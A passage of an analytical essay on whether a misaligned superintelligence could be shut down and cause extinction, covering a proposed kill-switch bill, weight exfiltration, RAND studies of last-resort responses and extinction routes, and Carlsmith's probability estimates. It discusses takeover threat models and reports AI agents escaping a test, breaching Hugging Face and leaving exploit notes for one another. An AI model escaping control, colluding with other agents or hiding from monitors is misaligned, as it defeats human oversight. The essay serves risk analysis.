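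People can keep *C* low if they start early. Customers usually depend on a service more than on a particular model, so a hospital with a contract for a second developer's model, or for an older version of its current one, can switch. Switching doesn't help if the substitute has the same flaw. Gruetzemacher also recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know the country can survive it.

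### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, no US law required AI developers to be able to shut down their own models, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 that would create that requirement. They cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported it.

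The bill is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). As Lieu drafted it, a company would fall under it by meeting all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices.
- It makes the system available to others through a hosted service or something similar.
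- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A company that reached the revenue threshold would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut it down completely. TechTarget points out that few companies reach the threshold, though some customers already ask for similar shutdown terms in their contracts with AI vendors.

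The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order any of these steps in an emergency. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that at least one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
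- Unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss of control, in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One example is gaining access to its own weights without permission.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request wouldn't suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion a year. If the fine were the only consequence, a company that earned more than that from a model would lose less by paying than by obeying. The department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

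The list of triggers fits the argument about a misaligned superintelligence fairly well, because concealment and interference with a shutdown would count before anyone had died. The main weakness is timing, since the secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident, and a company would have 15 days to report one. The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a new superintelligence might escape the law during its first months on sale unless regulators treated it as a version of an older product. A model that its developer used only internally would not meet the condition that it be offered to others. The department could change the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule each year, which might close some of these gaps.

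Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the June withdrawal and the breach at Hugging Face, but probably neither would have allowed an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing. The jailbreak that worried officials in June isn't on the bill's list of triggers.

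In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended.

### Copies that nobody can recall

All of these powers apply to machines with identifiable owners. When a company withdraws a model that it runs in the cloud, it keeps the weights and can be fairly confident that nobody else has them. If a thief or the model itself has already copied the weights elsewhere, withdrawing the model doesn't affect that copy.

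Copying a model can be quick. A 500-gigabyte file, about the size of the Kimi K2.6 model, takes 67 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Six copies could have been sent one after another in the seven hours that Anthropic had in June. Developers can make copying much harder by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At a hundredth of that speed, a single copy would take more than four and a half days, and someone might well notice. The limit only works if the system hasn't found a way around it.

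Shutting it down would require investigators to find every copy. If they have a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the rest, they have a 37 percent chance of finding all of 100 copies and almost no chance of finding all of 1,000. One missed copy can make as many new copies as the available disks can hold.

Every copy of a misaligned superintelligence needs chips to run on. If governments and cloud companies shut down the large data centers, a system that had been running as millions of copies might be left with a few. Whether those few could do serious harm depends on how capable each one is.

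Nobody can recall open weights once other people have downloaded them, although a government could order large hosting companies to stop running them. Most smaller hosts would probably fall below the revenue threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, though the bill would direct regulators, when they update its definitions, to consider how developers release their weights.

Even a successful shutdown under the bill would leave a copy of the model, because the company would have to preserve the weights. Investigators would need them to learn what went wrong, but a thief, or a company that hoped it had fixed the problem, could use them to run the model again.

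### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, examines what the United States could do about a system that had already spread around the world in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that the system threatens humanity on a large scale and can survive without human maintainers. He assesses three responses that would have worldwide reach and that the United States could start by itself on short notice.

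The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion creates sudden high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. A pulse near its maximum strength, at 50,000 volts per meter, would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimeter long. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. People would have to set off a real pulse to find out how much equipment would fail.

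This approach would also need many weapons. An electromagnetic pulse stays above three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land, some 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the first few for an attack and might retaliate. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people depend on, while the AI survived in shielded robots or restored itself from backups. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

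Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt finance, public safety and many other services, and it would be very hard to complete. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of those companies are probably outside the United States.
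- **Disabling the address book.** The domain name system translates names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would start to fail only after about a day. An AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- **Cutting physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some.

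These methods would only slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. They would not remove it from the computers it already occupied, so people would then have to hunt down the copies without the internet to coordinate the search.

The last option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needed. He also describes a hunter AI that would find copies and delete them. The hunter would have one advantage, since its owners could give it whole data centers while the escaped system had to rely on stolen machines. But it would have to be good at breaking into computers and adapting to a clever opponent, and people might lose control of it too. Vermeer rates these tools as relatively more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has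 built them and they remain highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may be ineffective against a system that has spread worldwide. This supports premise 5 for a system that has already escaped, but is little evidence about one still confined to its provider's machines. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, and says they would probably be better wherever officials could identify specific targets. His findings are therefore a strong reason to act early, while there are still specific machines to switch off.

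### Very costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher builds his plan around a similar distinction, between losses of control that people could reverse only with extreme sacrifice and losses they couldn't reverse at all. He argues that response plans are useful only for the first kind, and that the only useful work on the second is prevention.

For accidental cases, he proposes circuit breakers, which interrupt a system automatically and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading during a crash, and nuclear plants have a similar emergency shutdown. Circuit breakers for AI could be ready soon and would be politically easy to adopt. They suit accidents because breaking the connection between trading agents, for instance, stops a runaway interaction between them.

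Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation rather than automatic rules, because an AI that deliberately undermines human control would adapt to any rule it discovered. Officials would start by monitoring the AI more closely and isolating particular machines. If that failed, they would shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. In the worst case, they would shut down electricity and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Losing electricity on that scale could endanger billions of people.

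Even if people stopped the system, it might have left dormant copies on scattered devices that could start again when the power returned. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to eliminate the threat before they relax any of these measures. That could take a long time, and the harm from each extra day without power or networks would pressure officials to restore them too soon.

He is more hopeful about preparation. He argues that people could resist a superintelligence without outsmarting it, by relying on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. They could build autonomous machines that won't work without a person's cryptographic approval, and give power stations shutdown switches that only a human hand can operate. Such measures could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though with heavy losses. They would also make a system's victory less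 certain, which might deter it from trying.

The AI could still persuade or deceive the people who hold the keys. Researchers doing related security work at RAND accept this, and aim to force an AI to rely on methods such as persuasion that carry a significant risk of failure or detection. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from a superintelligence. It adds that this protection would also help against a superintelligence that obeyed a hostile government or a criminal. Defenders have to secure every system that matters, which is difficult because there are so many and the attacker can look for the weakest.

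### Would anyone know what to do?

RAND tested how officials might respond in four exercises that began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 50 participants, about a third of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the advisers learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

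During the first stage, the participants didn't know who was responsible, and their preferred responses were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if an AI had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before it spread. To shut down an AI in time, officials must therefore both notice the danger and recognize that an AI is behind it. A misaligned system might delay them considerably by making its attack look like the work of a foreign government.

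Participants in every exercise tried to shut down the affected machines, but thought the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or how to coordinate the many companies that make and run them. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case the AI already controlled the software. They also wanted a detailed response plan, but said the United States hadn't done the thinking needed to write one. RAND had already published recommendations on the subject in July 2025, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues.

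Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread. This is weak evidence for premise 5, because the designers had written the spread into the story. The confusion in the first stage is more informative, because it came from experienced people dealing with the kind of uncertainty a real attack would produce. They did find some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating any data center the attacker might have compromised. Officials could do that within hours, without first determining whether they were at war with China.

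## Would losing control of it lead to human extinction?

Premise 6 is that an uncontained superintelligence causes human extinction, and doesn't just leave people living under a system they can no longer stop.

### Four outcomes

"AI takes over" can mean at least four things. Loss of control means that people can't correct or stop a system, which need not hurt anyone. For example, some old computer worms still circulate on uncleaned machines but do little damage. In a catastrophe, enormous numbers of people die or whole societies stop functioning, but the survivors may recover. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose any real say in their future for good, though they may be numerous and even comfortable. Extinction means that nobody is left.

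Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares disempowered humans to chimpanzees. No single person or government rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how people run it. Chimpanzees are not extinct, although people have cleared much of their forest.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each of these outcomes needs its own evidence. An AI that could black out a continent could cause a catastrophe, but that wouldn't explain why every survivor would die. People live in many places, and some depend much less than others on power grids and supermarkets. The outcomes also needn't happen in order. People could hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take any of them back, without any disaster along the way.

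Sienicki and Sienicki also count a collapse from which survivors could never rebuild as a permanent outcome, alongside disempowerment and extinction. They write the probability of reaching any of the three as

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe),

where *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three once a catastrophe has happened. They give no numbers, so here are some invented ones. If the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent, *Q* is 90 percent, and the last term is 3 percent, the total is 5 percent. More than half of that comes from the route with no catastrophe, and stockpiling food and medicine would do nothing about it. The chance of extinction could be much lower than 5 percent, since it is only one of the three outcomes.

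### Why kill people it doesn't hate?

A superintelligence might kill people because they threaten its plans. Anyone who built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the second might be the only thing on Earth able to stop the first. Preventing people from building a rival would be useful for almost any goal. Killing them would work, but so would destroying the chip factories and watching for new ones. A superintelligence that could easily control chip production this way might have no reason to kill people.

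A superintelligence might also kill people as a side effect of using what they need to live. In a 2023 *Noema* article meant to calm fears about AI, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out that less intelligent species have sometimes wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, plants spread quickly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues used this to show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives, but it also shows that extinction can happen without anyone wanting it. A superintelligence that kept building power plants and factories could eventually leave people without farmland or a bearable climate.

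A superintelligence outside human control might leave people alone. At first it would need them to keep its chips running. Later, when it didn't, sparing them might take almost none of its resources. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system that could build solar collectors throughout the solar system could leave our share untouched and lose very little energy. Yudkowsky replies that very rich people don't give money to every stranger, even though each gift would be too small for them to miss.

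That answer is right if the system doesn't care about people at all. But sparing them would take only one part in two billion of the resources available to it, so even a trace of concern would be enough, and training on human text and human approval might well leave a trace. Thorstad's point about shutdown applies here too, because the argument works only if the system is almost totally indifferent to people. Carlsmith raises the related possibility that developers might directly remove a system's willingness to harm people but leave it willing to seize power, in which case it would disempower everyone without intentionally killing anyone.

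The argument that sparing people would take few resources is less reassuring in the early years. A system confined to Earth would give up a much larger share of the land and energy within its reach to spare them, and people could still build a rival. A system with only a trace of concern for people might also keep a few thousand of them in a reserve, which nobody would choose. That would make premise 6 false, but it would still be a bad outcome.

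### RAND's study

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, who also wrote RAND's study of last-resort ways to stop a rogue AI, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Their hypothesis, he writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove it, counting a scenario as extinction only if every human died.

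The RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate, and found nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. In their report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, the researchers say they "could find no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

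Vermeer's team found disease harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But the team judged that a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. Some communities would still isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and couldn't rule it out.

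Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Someone would have to make the gases on an industrial scale and hide the production from international monitoring.

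Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- The objective of causing extinction.
- Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to stay hidden for long enough.
- The ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone.

People often cite the study as reassurance. It does make extinction look much harder than films suggest, and nobody could bring about any of these scenarios by accident. But the study tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a conclusive extinction scenario, and one of the three routes may have refuted it. Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. The study also notes that an actor could combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable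 to the next natural disaster.

### Can it take control first and kill later?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected in a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods people already know about. A commenter answered that critics should then describe a fourth. It's reasonable to expect a much cleverer system to find methods that we can't, but we can't estimate the difficulty of a method nobody can describe. The objection therefore gives readers little reason to change their view of how powerful a superintelligence would be.

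The Observatory's better objection is that RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to hide, resist and repair the damage. Conquerors rarely kill everyone before taking control. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

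The Netherlands is a more complicated example than the reply suggests. Germany already had an army in the country, so its threats were believable in a way that threats from a program in a data center might not be. Most of the Dutch also survived the occupation, which shows that a conqueror can get what it wants without killing everyone. But the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and Dutch officials who kept doing their jobs made this easier. The occupation ended because armies came from outside, which couldn't happen if an AI controlled the whole world.

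So RAND's four requirements describe an attack on a world that humans still control, and are too strict for one where they have already lost control. An AI in charge wouldn't have to hide its actions, and it might not need to aim for extinction either. RAND is probably right that the three methods it studied would require that aim. But an AI could also cause extinction without intending to, by slowly covering farmland with factories, and Vermeer's team did not examine that possibility.

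Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar view. They agree that an AI needn't be hostile to cause a catastrophe, and add that a malicious person could use an obedient one to do so. They are just as firm that the ability to cause a catastrophe isn't enough for extinction, and that anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. RAND tried to explain this for each route to extinction and got furthest with climate, while Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately offer no such explanation. Neither study gives a probability of extinction.

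### Factories, robots and hired hands

RAND's fourth requirement, that the AI can run without people, is the hardest to get around. According to The Sociable, the report says that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that killed its maintenance workers too early would therefore soon stop working.

Richards and colleagues based much of their 2023 case on AI's dependence on people. Computers need mines, ships, power stations, cables and chip factories, and people run all of them. They argued that AI therefore doesn't compete with us for resources, because we supply it. In their view, a superintelligence would understand this and look after people, and fully automating the economy would take a long time and give people many chances to step in. They also expected robots to improve much more slowly than software, which engineers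 can copy almost instantly. Carlsmith adds that research often needs laboratories and physical experiments, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide.

The length of the delay would depend mostly on how fast robots could build more robots. Suppose an AI starts with a million robots and needs a billion to replace the people who keep its chips running. The number has to double ten times. If it doubles every year, the AI depends on people for ten years. If it doubles every three months, the AI depends on them for two and a half years, which is still a long time to keep a plan secret.

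An AI might not need a secret plan to get robots built, because companies have their own reasons for building them. It could wait until enough were in use and then take them over. A RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also says that the benefits of robots are likely to outweigh the risks in most settings, and that following existing good practice in securing machines could reduce those risks.

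An AI could also get people to do the work, as Karnofsky suggested. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that it could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire the people it needed. Richards and colleagues would respond by teaching people to recognize manipulation, as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That should help against an AI that lies about who it is, but it would do less against one that pays a fair wage for honest work, because an electrician hired to repair a data center's cooling system hasn't been tricked about the job.

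The AI's dependence on human labor therefore protects people from being killed much better than from being ruled. Workers in occupied countries have generally kept the power stations running because their own families needed the electricity. Workers under an AI could in principle shut the AI down by all stopping at once, but each would have to trust the others to join in, while the AI could read their messages and reward those who stayed at work.

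Physical limits make it unlikely that everyone would die within days of a takeover, unless the AI already had a large robot workforce or had invented a substitute for one. People could still be in danger once the AI had finished building the robots. By then, anyone who might have used the delay to fight back would have lived under its control for years.

### Would other AI systems stop it?

Whether a misaligned superintelligence succeeds in seizing power depends on how capable it is and how strong its opposition is. Carlsmith expects the opposition to have AI too by the time such a system exists, whereas the argument is usually framed as one superintelligence against unaided humans. He also notes that a system could outperform the best individual people without outperforming the best organizations equipped with the best technology.

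*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centers on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms it can't predict. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, and they expect AI to help defenders as well as attackers. Resilience would include hardening power stations and other infrastructure. For example, a dangerous command might need approval from five people in different places. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of getting each person's approval, and those chances were independent, it would have a one in 100,000 chance of getting all five. If an argument or forged order that worked on one person would work on all of them, the chance would be closer to 10 percent.

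Nielsen calls this kind of answer the best reply a skeptic can make. People have usually let new technologies develop and fixed problems as they arose, and he thinks there are thousands of successes for every failure such as leaded petrol. But he worries that institutions may not adapt in time, because even experts can badly misjudge what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also points out that a defense isn't guaranteed to be as cheap as the attack it has to stop.

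#### The defense of Hugging Face

The breach in July 2026 was defenders' first real test against AI agents from a leading developer. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first noticed the intrusion because it uses language models to sort its security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The agents took hours to reconstruct what had happened, which would usually take days.

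Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, later credited Hugging Face's security team and agents with detecting and stopping it.

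This counts in favor of AI defense. One of the attackers was more capable than anything OpenAI had released, and the defenders managed with a model that anyone could download. A defender doesn't have to be as capable as the attacker if the attacker leaves evidence of what it did.

But before anyone stopped them, the agents had stolen passwords and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. It had the chance to make this change because the agents were after answers to a test and weren't trying to destroy anything. Defenders facing an engineered disease might not get to improve their alerts afterward.

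The blocked requests also show that safeguards that stop customers from misusing a model can stop defenders from using it, while an escaped system is not bound by them. Hugging Face solved the problem with an open-weight model, but nobody can withdraw such a model once it has been released.

#### Could the guards change sides?

A defense made of AI systems works only if those systems stay loyal, or at least opposed to the attacker. If every leading model is misaligned, the defending systems are too. They would not all have the same goals, though, so they might compete with one another as readily as with us. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, but also that misaligned systems with quite different goals might coordinate against people.

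Whether an AI helps another system take over could depend on how likely the takeover is to succeed. For example, an AI that guards a power grid might get 10 units of whatever it values by doing its job. If it joins the plot instead, it gets 50 units if the plot succeeds and nothing if it fails. When the plot has a 15 percent chance of success, joining is worth 7.5 units on average, so the AI does better by guarding the grid. When the chance rises to 30 percent, joining is worth 15 units, so the AI joins. It could therefore be perfectly reliable while people were firmly in charge and desert them as soon as they began to lose. Carlsmith describes the general danger that a misaligned system might behave well for years, until the damage done by other systems made rebellion worth the risk.

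The guard in such a plot would have to trust a power-hungry ally to hand over the guard's share afterward, with no court to enforce the bargain. People could also raise the reward for reporting a plot. If the reward were 20 units, a 30 percent chance of success would no longer be enough to make joining worthwhile.

There is little evidence that AI systems cooperate against people's wishes. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, agents left notes for later agents on how to exploit a weakness they had found, according to Union of Arab Banks' *Hugging Face Hack Exposes The Open-Weight AI Cybersecurity Paradox*. These agents all worked for one developer on similar tasks, so they lost nothing by helping one another. The tests don't show whether rival companies' models would cooperate when their goals conflicted, and a society that relied on AI guards would be wise to get them from several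 developers.

### Carlsmith's six numbers

Few people have tried to put a probability on each step of an argument like this one. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, did so in 2021. His argument also has six premises, but it uses a different set, which concerns the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
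|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
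| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 percent. The table doesn't include extinction because his last premise is about the loss of humanity's prospects, which people could survive. To get a probability of extinction, he would have needed a seventh number, the chance that such a takeover ends with everyone dead. If that chance were one half, the figure would fall to about 2.6 percent.

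The fifth premise is about whether the damage would escalate. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but far short of the end of human control. He expected people to respond to early disasters with recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans, just as nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors. He still gave a 40 percent chance that these responses wouldn't be enough, because a world that had already let the problem get that bad would be in serious trouble.

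#### Changing two of them

Small disagreements about the premises make a large difference to the answer.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| First two premises certain | 9.9% |
| Third and fifth premises at 80% each | 21% |
| Third and fifth premises at 20% each | 1.3% |

Events have made the second row the most relevant. By late 2026, companies were competing hard to sell AI agents that could plan long tasks. Someone who thinks this has established the first two premises, and who agrees with Carlsmith about everything else, should roughly double his estimate. Carlsmith himself had already raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

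Carlsmith acknowledged that his overall estimate was unstable. He got about 1 percent when he used low probabilities for every premise and about 40 percent when he used high ones. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

#### Are the premises independent?

Multiplying the probabilities is correct even when the premises depend on one another, provided that each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, as Carlsmith's are supposed to. Critics often say that multiplying is wrong because the premises are not independent, but this is a mathematical mistake.

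The difficulty is psychological, and he acknowledges it. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out true and to revise everything else accordingly. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI is hard to control, and each of three premises has a 90 percent chance of being true. In the other, AI is easy to control, and each has a 10 percent chance. Considered separately, every premise has a 50 percent chance, and someone who multiplied those figures would get 12.5 percent. But the chance that all three are true is

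0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365,

or about 37 percent, nearly three times as high. If the first premise turns out true, we are probably in the hard world, so the second should rise from 50 to 82 percent, and the third to 89 percent. A person who forgets to make those revisions will be far too optimistic.

Carlsmith's figures don't obviously contain this error. He says that assuming his second and third premises made the fourth much more likely, and he put its probability at 65 percent. Outsiders can't check whether he revised it enough.

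He named two other ways the method can mislead. Someone who never likes to go above 90 percent can't give a ten-step argument more than a 35 percent chance, however good each step is, so dividing an argument into more steps makes it look weaker. The conclusion might also be true even if a premise is false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He thought this might justify adding a percentage point or two to his estimate. To partially check the first problem, he shortened the argument to three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This check is weak because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones.

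The calculation is most useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who put the overall risk at 1 percent and 20 percent may find that they agree on four of the six premises and can focus on the other two.

### What experts say

AI researchers and executives often give their own estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes a disaster of this kind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) collected several of these estimates.

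| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 25% |
| Elon Musk | About 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | 10% to 20% |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

These estimates cover different outcomes. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, which could leave most people alive. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Vermeer doubts that the numbers are much use for making policy. He says forecasters usually put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10 percent, which is below most of the figures in the table.

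Surveys avoid the problem of picking out famous people, but their results still depend on how the questions are worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked groups of them slightly different questions. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. Another estimated the chance that this would happen because people were unable to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine and doubled the median answer.

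These figures are estimates for the whole chain of premises, not premise 6 alone, so they take into account the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence or that it turns out to be friendly. Someone who gives a total of 10 percent might think that loss of control is unlikely but would almost certainly be fatal, or that it is likely but most people would survive it.
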